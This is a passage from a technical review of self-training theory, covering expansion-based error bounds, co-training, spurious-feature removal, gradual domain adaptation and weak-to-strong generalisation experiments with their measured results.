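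A factor of 3.2 is barely enough, since even with perfect separation the bound would only take the error from 6.26% to about 5.7%. The error actually fell to 4.31% after self-training on 10,000 further unlabelled images per category with a consistency penalty. The factor is also quite uncertain. It depends on the distance that counts as "near", and Wei and colleagues seem to have picked their value, 19.765, to make the share come out at 20%. The search may also have missed some neighbours, in which case the true factor is higher. More importantly, the theorem needs every group of mistakes to expand, but this experiment measured only the mistakes as a whole, so it could easily have missed one isolated group. Wei and colleagues checked separation only by looking at the pairs.

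The experiment also tested whether neighbours do the correcting. The student was right on 67.27% of the mislabelled images that the search found, excluding those almost identical to their starting image. It was more likely to be right when the mislabelled image was closer to its starting image, as the theory predicts. Neither image in any of these pairs was in the self-training data, so the correction carried over to new inputs. But the search started from ordinary images and moved as little as it could, so it mostly found the mistakes that are easiest to fix, those close to correctly labelled images. On ordinary images, the student's error was only about 31% lower than the teacher's.

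In another test, Wei and colleagues added the parts of their objective one at a time. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then self-trained it on unlabelled handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the digits was 85.4% before self-training, 92.3% with pseudo-labels alone, and 97.6% with a consistency penalty added. Two further changes, which encouraged the network to be stable even where it rejected a pseudo-label, raised accuracy to 98.9%. These figures are probably too high, because they are the best results from single runs, with settings tuned on the data used for scoring. Still, the order of the results was much the same for six pairs of datasets.

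Training on a sample can work even though the sample itself doesn't expand, because networks generalise. If a network is consistent on the training inputs by a wide enough margin that small disturbances to its internal layers don't change its answers, it will usually be consistent on unseen inputs too, including those that link one training image to another. Wei and colleagues use an existing result of this kind to show that the number of unlabelled inputs required grows polynomially with the number of dimensions, rather than exponentially as in earlier methods based on the cluster assumption. The guarantee assumes that some network can separate the true classes with a large margin. It also assumes that training finds a network with a low score on the objective, which nobody has proved for deep networks in general.

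All of these experiments used images, where it is fairly clear which small changes preserve the class, since a dog shifted by a few pixels is still a dog. In text, however, a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the results don't automatically apply there, let alone to moral cases.

### From co-training to label propagation

The idea that linked cases should share a label is older than deep learning. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) set out to find course home pages on university websites. Each page has two descriptions, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it, and either might be enough to classify the page. They trained one classifier on each kind of description. In every round, each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about and added them to the shared training set.

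Blum and Mitchell had 1,051 pages, kept 263 for testing and gave the classifiers true labels for only 12. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labels alone. The classifier that used the words on the pages improved most, with its error falling from 12.9% to 6.2%. The error of the one that used the words in links fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. Labelling every page "not a course page" would have given an error of 22%. These figures are averages over five random splits of one dataset, and Blum and Mitchell call the results preliminary.

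Their explanation uses a graph much like the ring. Two pages with identical text or identical link text must have the same label. Chains of such pairs form connected groups, and one true label is enough to label a whole group. They note that Yarowsky's earlier method for telling apart the meanings of a word can be described the same way. Within one document, "plant" nearly always has a single meaning, either a factory or a living thing, so the document links all its uses of the word.

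Blum and Mitchell's main theorem assumes that the two descriptions are independent once you know the class. A weak starting rule is then enough. Suppose a rule based on links flags 30% of course pages and 10% of other pages, so its error rates are 0.7 and 0.1. Under independence, its mistakes are scattered at random within each class, whatever words are on the page. A classifier trained on the words can therefore treat them as random noise, and known methods can learn through such noise as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. Blum and Mitchell doubted that real pages satisfy the independence assumption, partly because the theorem it leads to is so strong.

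Balcan, Blum and Yang's *Co-Training and Expansion* replaces independence with a much weaker condition. Co-training makes progress only on examples where one classifier is confident and the other isn't, because the confident one can supply a label for the other to learn from. The condition requires the share of such examples to be at least ε times the share where both are confident or the share where neither is, whichever is smaller. The set of confidently labelled examples then grows each round until it covers nearly the whole class. The condition can hold even when each cluster of page texts occurs with only three clusters of link texts, provided that the connections between clusters are well spread, whereas independence would require each cluster to occur with all of them.

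Their proof makes the strong assumption that a classifier is never confident and wrong. To see what happens without this assumption, they simulated clusters from two classes. Each cluster linked to three others, and a small share of the links led to the wrong class. They started with a few confident labels in the positive class and let them spread. Accuracy rose as the labels filled the positive class, then fell as labels that had leaked into the negative class spread there just as quickly. Accuracy peaked roughly when the covered share of the positives and the wrongly covered share of the negatives added up to 1. The same pattern appeared when 10%, 1% or 0.1% of links were wrong, but the peak came later at the lower rates.

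The wrong links in that simulation correspond to μ in Wei and colleagues' theorem. But the negative class in the simulation had no labels of its own to contradict those that leaked in. In Wei and colleagues' objective, the teacher labels both classes, so a label that leaks into the wrong class contradicts correct pseudo-labels there. This let them drop the assumption that confident labels are always right and quantify the damage.

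Their theorem still assumes that each class is well connected, which may not be true of a class made up of loosely linked subclasses, such as dog breeds. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) requires expansion only within each subgroup, which can be as specific as poodles eating dog food or Labradors eating meat. The teacher is trained on one set of data, such as the poodles, and the student must work on another. If neighbours link the training data to the new data within a subgroup, labels can spread from one to the other, even if the teacher is entirely wrong on the new data.

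They also change how the student trades consistency against the pseudo-labels. Wei and colleagues add the two penalties together, so a student can buy some inconsistency by fitting the teacher better. Cai and colleagues fix a ceiling instead. The student may be inconsistent on at most a share μ of the inputs, and among the students that meet this limit they pick the one that agrees most with the teacher. In the ordinary case, where the teacher's data and the student's are the same, and with an expansion factor of at least 2 for groups of up to half a subgroup, the bound becomes

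student's error ≤ 12μ/γ

γ is the teacher's margin, the amount by which the right label must beat every other label in each subgroup. With two classes and a teacher that is right on 90% of every subgroup, γ is 0.8. If μ is 0.5%, the bound is 7.5%, worse than the 5.2% from Wei and colleagues with c = 6. If μ is 0.05%, the new bound falls to 0.75%, while the earlier one is still 4.1% because it always includes a fixed fraction of the teacher's error. So the newer result is stronger when separation is very good. In practice, though, someone has to set the ceiling without knowing μ. If it is too high, the student can keep more mistakes, and if it is too low, it rules out the correct answers.

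Cai and colleagues tested the idea on images in broad categories, with different subclasses in the training data and the new data. A classifier trained only on the labelled images scored 56.7% on the new subclasses. The best competing method, which tries to make the network represent the two sets of data similarly, reached 64.0%, and a version of *FixMatch* reached 72.6%. Accuracy on the original subclasses fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. All the methods began from a network that had already learned, without labels, to place similar images close together. This may explain much of why the labels spread to the new subclasses, because subclasses that look quite different as raw pixels can be neighbours in such a network's internal representation.

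The margin γ has to be positive in every subgroup, so the teacher's quality still matters. The consistency rule treats correct and wrong labels alike. If the teacher had labelled eight of the ten newsletters in the ring as spam, a consistent student would have labelled all ten as spam, overruling the two correct labels.

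## How accurate must the first labels be, and does repetition help?

In the ring of ten newsletters, a strictly consistent student follows the majority, so the starting threshold is 50% accuracy. Self-training moves towards the right answer if the first labels are more accurate than that, and away from it if they are less accurate.

Most theorems give a starting accuracy that is good enough but leave open whether a worse start would fail. For example, Wei and colleagues assume that the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, but a student might still improve on a teacher that mislabels 40%.

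### Two symmetric clusters

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, prove a result of this kind for a classifier with a straight boundary. Their conditions on the data are strict:

- The two classes are equally common and their centres lie at opposite points, m and −m.
- Around each centre the examples spread equally in every direction and thin out steadily with distance.
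- The spread has no long tails, isn't squeezed into a thin slice, and leaves a minimum density near the centre.

The best possible boundary then runs midway between the centres, at right angles to the line that joins them.

The algorithm starts from a teacher. At each step, it labels a fresh batch of unlabelled examples by which side of the current boundary they fall on, adjusts the classifier slightly to fit those labels, and rescales the weights to length 1. The rescaling stops the classifier from lowering the loss just by making its scores larger.

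The theorem requires the teacher's error to be below a constant C, which depends on the shape of the clusters and the loss but not on the number of dimensions d. With on the order of d/ε² unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, the final error is then within ε of the best possible with high probability. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many unlabelled examples but no more true labels.

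The proof tracks the angle θ between the classifier's current direction and the ideal one. On average, correctly labelled examples pull the classifier towards the ideal. Each mislabelled example both removes a correct pull and adds a wrong one. When the error is below C, the correct pulls exceed the wrong ones by at least a constant times sin²θ, so the classifier keeps turning until θ is close to zero.

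Frei and colleagues' title calls the initial teacher a weak learner, but their theorem requires a very accurate one. For bell-curve clusters, the highest error rate it allows, C, is at most about 0.16%, or half that with the usual logistic loss. If the centres lie one standard deviation from the midpoint, even the best classifier errs on 16% of examples, so no teacher qualifies. They acknowledge that some overlapping clusters rule out a good enough start. They also prove that a number of true labels proportional to the dimension d is enough to train a suitable teacher, but the constants in that proof require the centres to be dozens of standard deviations apart.

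The small constant comes mostly from the method of proof. In this symmetric setup, the sideways scatter of the examples cancels out on average, and the remaining pull points the right way for any teacher that is more accurate than chance. With unlimited unlabelled data, the threshold is therefore 50%, as in the ring. The pull is very weak near 50%, so noise from small batches can overwhelm it.

The same symmetry shows what happens below the threshold, since swapping all the teacher's labels reverses every step of training. A teacher that is wrong on 99.9% of examples therefore moves towards the exact opposite of the best classifier and ends up wrong on nearly everything, because the unlabelled data contains no information about which cluster is spam.

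### Dropping a misleading feature

Real teachers' mistakes often share a cause. Suppose all the spam that the user marked happened to arrive at night, but arrival time is unrelated to spam in the rest of the mail. The filter learns to use arrival time, a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label only in the labelled data.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training on the unsorted mail can remove this habit. Their version refreshes the pseudo-labels after every small training step. In effect, it minimises a loss of e^(−|score|), which is low when the filter is certain and doesn't depend on the true label.

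A simplified example shows when this helps. Suppose the score is the sum of a content part and a time part. The time part is +1 at night and −1 by day, and night and day are equally likely.

| Content part of the score | Average loss with the time part | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

When the content gives no clue, arrival time makes the filter more certain, so training strengthens its reliance on arrival time. When the content part is 2, arrival time moves the score to 1 or 3. The loss rises more at 1 than it falls at 3, so training weakens that reliance. About nine such messages balance one message without a clue. Messages with a content part of 5 have a much weaker effect, and it takes about 170 of them to balance one. The correction therefore depends on having many messages that are fairly clear but not extreme. If almost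 all the mail is obvious and a few messages are ambiguous, the reliance on arrival time can grow even though the filter starts out very accurate.

The theorem has three conditions. In the unlabelled data, the spurious feature must follow a bell curve and be independent of the label. The useful features must form a limited number of groups, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too sharp, and some classifier that uses only these features must reach a low loss. The starting classifier must have a similarly low loss, give the useful features at least half the maximum weight, and rely only a little on the spurious one. If these conditions hold, the weight on the spurious feature falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabelled examples.

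This theorem covers the removal of the spurious feature but not the final accuracy. For a single useful feature whose distribution is a mix of two bell curves, Chen and colleagues also prove that a classifier with a low enough starting error converges to the best one.

One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 95% of the time in the labelled data and was random in the unlabelled data. A network trained on the labelled digits scored 82% on digits with random colours, and self-training raised this to 91%. When the colour matched 97% of the time in the labelled data, the network started at 72% and self-training reduced its accuracy to 67%. The starting accuracy above which self-training helps is therefore probably between 72% and 82% in this experiment, but accuracy is not the only factor, because the worse network also relied more on colour.

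Another test used celebrity photos, with hair colour perfectly correlated with gender in the labelled data. Accuracy at predicting gender rose from 81% to 88%, and most of the corrected photos showed blond women, men who weren't blond, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles. The network also kept training on the labelled photos, which may have helped keep it from reinforcing its own errors.

Chen and colleagues recommend self-training on large, diverse unlabelled datasets to reduce bias, for example when race predicts reoffending only because of how the labelled cases were selected. But checking whether the first classifier is good enough for this requires some true labels from the new population.

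### What more rounds can add

Wei and colleagues' theorem covers a single round. If the student then becomes the teacher and the conditions still hold, the bound applies again, with the student's error in place of the teacher's. With an expansion factor c of 6 and a separation failure rate μ of 0.5%, each round gives

new limit = 0.4 × old limit + 1.2%

Starting from 10%, the limit falls to 5.2%, 3.3% and 2.5%. To find where it stops, set the new limit equal to the old one and call it e:

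e = 2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

Multiplying by c − 1 and collecting terms gives (c − 3)e = 2cμ, so

e = 2cμ/(c − 3)

With c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the floor is 2%. Each round multiplies the distance from the floor by 2/(c − 1), so a smaller c slows the approach as well as raising the floor.

| Expansion factor c (μ = 0.5%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2% |
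| 4 | 10% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 4% |
| 3.2 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 16% |

The last row uses the expansion factor that Wei and colleagues estimated for generated images. With that factor the limit rises, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Even with a very large expansion factor, the floor stays above 2μ, because more rounds don't remove links between neighbours from different classes. Better separation between classes lowers the floor in direct proportion.

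All these figures are calculated from an upper bound on error, not measured. A student's error could be far below 2%, and a student could do worse than a teacher with 1% error, because the bound then allows 1.6%.

The arithmetic also holds only if the theorem's conditions are met in every round, including the limit on error within each class. The bound limits the student's total error but not how the errors are spread. With two equally common classes, a total error of 5.2% means at most 10.4% of either class is mislabeled, well within the permitted third. With ten equally common classes, the same total could mean 52% of one class is mislabeled, so the student would not qualify as a teacher and the second round would have no guarantee. Self-training often neglects its weakest classes, so the per-class condition is probably the most fragile part of the argument.

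Repetition can help under these conditions because a student that still makes errors must also still be inconsistent. With c = 6 and an error of 5.2%, its answers must change under some permitted alteration on at least 4.3% of inputs, and the next round's consistency penalty acts on those inputs.

Without expansion, repeating self-training can do harm even if the data never change. Kumar and colleagues study classifiers with a straight boundary and use the ramp loss, which runs from 0 to 1 and also penalises correct answers too close to the boundary. They show that one round can double this loss, and prove that after T rounds it is at most T + 1 times the starting loss. If the loss starts at 0.01, it is therefore at most 0.11 after ten rounds.

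### Many small steps

The effect of repetition also depends on the size of each step. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) analyses a classifier with a straight boundary on two bell-curve clusters. Each round uses a fresh batch of unlabelled data, and the student trains until it fits its pseudo-labels as well as the regulariser allows. The analysis assumes that the numbers of dimensions and examples are both very large and grow in proportion.

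Self-training over few rounds works best when it discards unreliable pseudo-labels, makes the rest fairly hard and changes the classifier a lot each round. Over many rounds, soft labels, weak regularisation and moderately large batches work better. A student that fits soft labels without regularisation copies its teacher, so a weak regulariser moves it only slightly each round. Takahashi argues that these small updates collect information from each batch with almost no noise and gradually turn the boundary in the right direction. The limited number of rounds in Kumar and colleagues' rotated-digits experiment may explain why they got much better results from hard labels.

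When the classes are about equally common, the final classifier performs nearly as well as one trained on true labels for all the data. When one class is much rarer, self-training still improves on the first classifier but falls well short of full labelling. The best boundary then lies nearer the rare class, and the classifier keeps it there with a bias term, a constant added to every score. Over many rounds, the other weights can grow large relative to the bias, which moves the boundary back towards the midpoint between the classes. Takahashi proposes keeping the first classifier's bias and changing gradually from soft to hard labels. In the calculations, these two changes bring self-training close to full labelling.

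Takahashi calls the main results predictions because they rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but has not been proved valid in general. Takahashi checks the predictions against simulations.

Zhang (2022), in *How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?*, proves that repeated self-training converges at a steady rate for a network with one hidden layer. Both the rate and the final accuracy improve on the order of 1/√M, where M is the number of unlabelled examples. Halving a term of that order takes four times as much data, so each further batch helps less than the one before. According to Takahashi, the proof assumes a suitable starting point, inputs from a single bell curve, and noise-free labels that a network of the same kind could reproduce exactly. The network predicts numbers rather than classes, so the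 proof doesn't cover clusters.

### When the data keep moving

A teacher can also fall below the threshold because the data change. For example, a spam filter trained on old messages gradually becomes less accurate as spam changes from year to year. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar and colleagues ask whether self-training on each year's unlabelled data can keep the filter accurate.

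One test used American high school yearbook portraits, with gender as the label. A network trained on photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the newest photos raised this to 77%, and working through the years in between raised it to 84%. Going in order helped much more on the rotated digits used to compare hard and soft labels. Accuracy on the most rotated digits was 32% without self-training, 33% with self-training directly on them, 38% with all the angles pooled together, and 88% with the angles in order.

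Small steps help because the teacher still labels most of the next batch correctly, but the steps have to be small for each example. In another version, each batch contained a larger share of steeply rotated digits than the last. The mix changed slowly, but each new digit was about 55 degrees away from the ones the network had been trained on, and accuracy reached only 33.5%.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Let ρ be the furthest that any example moves in one shift, and 1/R the margin that the classifier tries to keep between the examples and its boundary. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, each shift multiplies the upper bound on the loss by 2/(1 − ρR), which is at least 2 however small the shift is. If ρ is a quarter of the margin, the factor is 2.67, and a starting loss of 1% gives a bound of about 51% after four shifts.

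Kumar and colleagues also prove that the loss can actually grow exponentially. They construct cases in which it doubles every two shifts, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so a loss of 1% reaches 50% within 14 shifts. These are worst cases, and the yearbook results show that outcomes on real data can be far better.

Kumar and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate under stronger assumptions. Suppose each class is a bell curve with equal spread in all directions, its centre stays at least a distance B from the midpoint between the classes, and it moves by at most B/4 per shift. If the first classifier is close enough to the best one, every round recovers the best classifier for the new data. However, the proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a training method that always finds the best solution near the previous classifier.

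Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, weaken the exponential growth without assuming bell curves. They require that small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the classifier's score, and that small changes in the score cause only limited changes in the loss. The loss of any fixed classifier on two datasets then differs by at most a constant times the distance between them, meaning how far you would have to move the data, on average, to turn one set into the other. Each round therefore adds to the error instead of multiplying it. The final limit is

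starting error + (terms of order TΔ, T/√n and 1/√(nT))

where T is the number of shifts, Δ the average size of a shift and n the number of unlabelled examples per shift. The last term leaves out logarithmic factors.

Suppose every example moves by 1% of the margin per shift, the starting loss is 1%, and unlabelled data are unlimited. The limit from Kumar and colleagues passes 100% after six shifts, while the newer one grows by on the order of one percentage point per shift. When shifts are nearly as large as the margin, the newer limit is also useless, because it allows each shift to add as much as the full range of the loss.

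The product TΔ is the total distance the data travel, so a direct route gives a better guarantee than a winding one. The formula also implies a best number of intermediate steps, because more steps give the classifier more data but each round adds a small error from its finite sample. Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including rotated digits and yearbook portraits, and found that the error fell and then rose as they added steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis and improves on the bound from Kumar and colleagues.

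Neither analysis covers filtering pseudo-labels by confidence, although Kumar and colleagues dropped the least confident 10% in each round of their experiments. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse this kind of threshold, which accepts a fixed percentage of predictions instead of all those above a fixed score. Their bound has separate terms for the inputs the threshold rejects and the wrong pseudo-labels it accepts. Accepting a smaller percentage increases the first term and reduces the second. Under conditions they call mild, both terms grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10.

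The bound has a separate term for the shift, so filtering doesn't make a large shift safe. Controlling wrong pseudo-labels also depends on assumptions about the classifier, such as that its confidence tracks its accuracy, and repeated training on hard labels tends to weaken that link. When a language model learns from its own preferred answers, training also changes which answers it has to judge in the next round, so the data can shift even when the requests stay the same.

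## Can a student correct a teacher whose mistakes follow a pattern?

A trained model's mistakes follow a pattern. A mail filter that mislabels a newsletter, for example, gives it the same wrong label every time. A careless clerk might instead misfile one message in ten, regardless of content. The right label is then still the most common one among similar messages, so a student trained on the clerk's labels can learn it.

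Much of the theory of noisy labels assumes that a random process has corrupted the correct labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this theory doesn't apply to labels from a model, because a model's mistakes aren't random. In their account, a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors elsewhere. The outcome depends on how easily the particular student can reproduce those mistakes.

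### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known experiments on this come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term weak-to-strong generalisation, in a paper of that name, for cases where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. They used a small model as a stand-in for people who, in the future, must supervise models more capable than themselves.

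They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on true labels, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on true labels to get a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

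| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
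| Predicting which answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Fine-tuning first on the text of the answers, by roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to training on AI feedback, and it had the worst results. Even when Burns and colleagues combined the extra fine-tuning with stopping at the best moment, which they could identify only by using true labels, the student recovered only about 30–40% of the gap.

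The confidence loss rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. The same pressure made the mail filter more confident that newsletters were spam. It probably helps here because the large student's own predictions are often better than its teacher's labels. When the student was only slightly larger than the teacher, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

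With plain training, students also copied their teachers a good deal. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have learned some of the mistakes. On reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion in theory, that the student needs an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

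Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their errors, whereas the students had little practice at predicting a smaller model's errors.

They also tried a consistency penalty, the kind Wei and colleagues' theorem relies on. The student reworded each input and was penalized if its answer changed. This did not improve results on the language benchmarks they tried, though they describe the tests as preliminary and did not fully tune the method.

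### Which mistakes a student copies

To separate the number of mistakes from their pattern, Burns and colleagues set up a case where the student could copy its teacher perfectly. They used a language model's internal representations of science questions, each a long list of numbers. The teacher and student were both linear classifiers, but the teacher saw only the first part of each list and the student saw all of it. The student could match the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra numbers, and it hardly improved on the teacher.

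They then replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they instead added random mistakes on top of a teacher's own, the student corrected the random ones but reproduced the teacher's pattern of mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the original teacher.

In another test, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and flipped the labels of particular examples, such as the longest ones or those on which the strong model was least sure. The share of the gap recovered varied widely depending on the examples chosen. When the longest examples were mislabeled, which is an easy pattern to learn, the student started copying the errors much sooner than it copied a weak model's errors.

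In another experiment, each question included the teacher's verdict, so the student could copy it by reading. On average, the student recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it recovered about 5%, though this varied widely between tasks, compared with about 80% originally.

### When contradicting the teacher pays off

Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Consider one true class, such as legitimate mail, and let α be the share of it that the teacher mislabels. Let D be the share on which the student contradicts the teacher, and k the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. With two classes, every contradiction either corrects a mistake or makes a new one, so the student's error consists of

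new mistakes (D − αk) + old mistakes it keeps (α − αk) = D + α(1 − 2k)

This is below α only when D is less than 2αk, which means that more than half of the contradictions must be corrections.

Expansion makes k large. Lang and colleagues measure it between the cases the teacher labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly. For a group of correctly labelled cases on which the student is right, the share of wrongly labelled cases that are neighbours of the group must be at least c times the group's share of the correctly labelled cases. If c is 0.8 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled cases, at least 72% of the teacher's mistakes are neighbours of the cases the student got right. A student that gives neighbours the same answer therefore corrects at least 72% of the teacher's mistakes. Because c compares two shares, 1 is already a high value, whereas the earlier theorem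 uses a factor of more than 3.

The theorem's other conditions ensure that the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled cases, so k is at least 3c/4. For a fully consistent student, this gives

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2)

If the teacher mislabels 10% of the class, the student contradicts it on 10%, and c is 0.8, the bound on the student's error is 8%. If c were 0.5, the bound would be 12.5%, which is above the teacher's 10% error and so doesn't guarantee improvement. If the student isn't fully consistent, the bound gains an extra term, equal to 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of cases where its answer is unstable.

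The earlier theorem counts an answer as unstable if any permitted alteration to the input changes it. This is a harsh test for text, because a thorough search would probably find a rewording that flips the answer to almost any message. Lang and colleagues instead measure how often a random neighbour gets a different answer. If answers differ for 1% of random neighbours on average, then at most 10% of inputs can have a rate above 10%. This looser condition requires the data to satisfy a stricter kind of expansion, which must still hold when a small fraction of the links is ignored. Otherwise a few rare links could make a neighbourhood look much larger than it is.

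Their theory also covers cases where the teacher gives no label at all, an effect they call coverage expansion. Suppose every group of unlabelled cases has neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones, in proportion to the size of the group. In the best case, where c is 1 and the student is fully consistent, its error on the unlabelled cases is at most

(D − α) / (1 − 2α)

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of the labelled cases and the student disagrees with it on 14% of them, the student is then wrong on at most 5% of the unlabelled cases. Blum and Mitchell's theorem about web pages with two independent descriptions is a special case.

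### Measuring expansion with paraphrases

Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, using a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. Only 6% of reviews were labelled. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

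Checking every possible group of reviews is computationally infeasible, but the theorem needs expansion only for groups that some version of the student could produce. This makes it possible to estimate expansion from a limited sample, provided one can find a neighbour for each review. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take a review that the teacher mislabelled, such as a negative one that calls the film "an incredible burden" to watch.
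2. Have a paraphrasing model reword it without either of the two words, which gives a neighbour with no label.
3. Have GPT-4 reword that version to include "horrible", which gives a neighbour that the teacher labels correctly.
4. Train the student and find the share of mislabelled reviews whose correctly labelled neighbour it gets right. Divide this by the share of all correctly labelled reviews that it gets right.
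5. Repeat with five random subsets of the training data and keep the lowest ratio.

At each rewording, a classifier trained on true labels rejected any version that seemed to have changed sides.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
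| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

These bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. On negative reviews, a student that disagrees with the teacher on only 12% must be right on at least 97% of the correctly labelled reviews and, with c at 0.848, must correct at least 82% of the teacher's mistakes. On positive reviews the same calculation guarantees only 75% and 37%, so the bound on the student's error is above the teacher's own error. The student did fail to correct the teacher there. Its accuracy averaged 69.1% over the five runs, compared with 67.1% for the teacher, but the runs varied by more than that difference.

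The measurements also show that the earlier theorem is demanding. It requires every group of mistakes to have more correctly labelled neighbours than it has members. Lang and colleagues translate this into a minimum ratio of 0.49 for positive reviews, but they measured 0.32.

A student that received only word counts did much worse than the SentenceBERT student. It could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and it reproduced the teacher's labels exactly. It predicted "negative" for all of the 94% of reviews without labels, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% when it trained on true labels for all the reviews.

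This evidence is encouraging but narrow. It covers one dataset, one teacher with a two-word rule, and a student representation chosen in advance. The positive reviews with labels make up about 2% of the data, roughly 500 of the 25,000 test reviews. Five training runs may have missed the group with the worst expansion, and Lang and colleagues left out the term for unstable answers when they calculated the bounds. The procedure also needs true labels to sort the reviews and vet the paraphrases, so it can help explain why a student improved, but someone with only pseudo-labels can't use it to predict whether theirs will.

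### A student identical to its teacher

In ordinary self-training, the student has the teacher's architecture and often its weights too. Like the word-count student, it can therefore represent all of the teacher's mistakes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple student, a linear model on fixed features with unlimited data and no regularisation. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth and split the teacher's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. The student inherits the part it can express and filters out the rest. Its gain is

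(the teacher's error that the student can't express) − A

where A is the error that would remain even with true labels, because the features can't express the whole truth. If the teacher uses the same features, the only error the student can't express is the missing part of the truth, which is A itself. The gain is then exactly zero, and the student is a copy.

A teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how useful it is. In one of Li and Cai's examples, weak teachers have the same average squared error of 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether its features can express the larger part of the teachers' errors.

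A common theoretical result seems to offer a way to detect improvement without true labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises it as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how far the trained student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, so more disagreement would mean more improvement. But these analyses often assume that the student can represent the truth exactly, which makes A zero.

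Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the teachers' predictions, the trained students and the misfit of 1 are all identical, and only the truth differs. Training on a given teacher's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one case and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. They prove that any method without true labels must misjudge whether training raises or lowers the error at least half the time in one of the two cases. Little information is missing, though. The number of true labels needed to choose how to weight several teachers depends on how many differences between the teachers' students are unresolved, not on the size of the student. The number of unresolved differences is at most one fewer than the number of teachers.

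If a student identical to its teacher improves on it, the gain must come from a consistency penalty, new structure in the unlabelled data, or a restriction that keeps the student from copying the teacher completely.

Limiting how many of the teacher's predictions a student sees can be enough to let it correct the teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, both trained to convergence without regularisation. The student is trained on the teacher's predictions for m new inputs. If m is at least the number of parameters, those predictions determine the teacher's weights and the student copies them. If m is smaller, training finds the smallest weights that fit the predictions, and these keep only part of what the teacher learned. The student improves on the teacher if the lost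 part is mostly noise.

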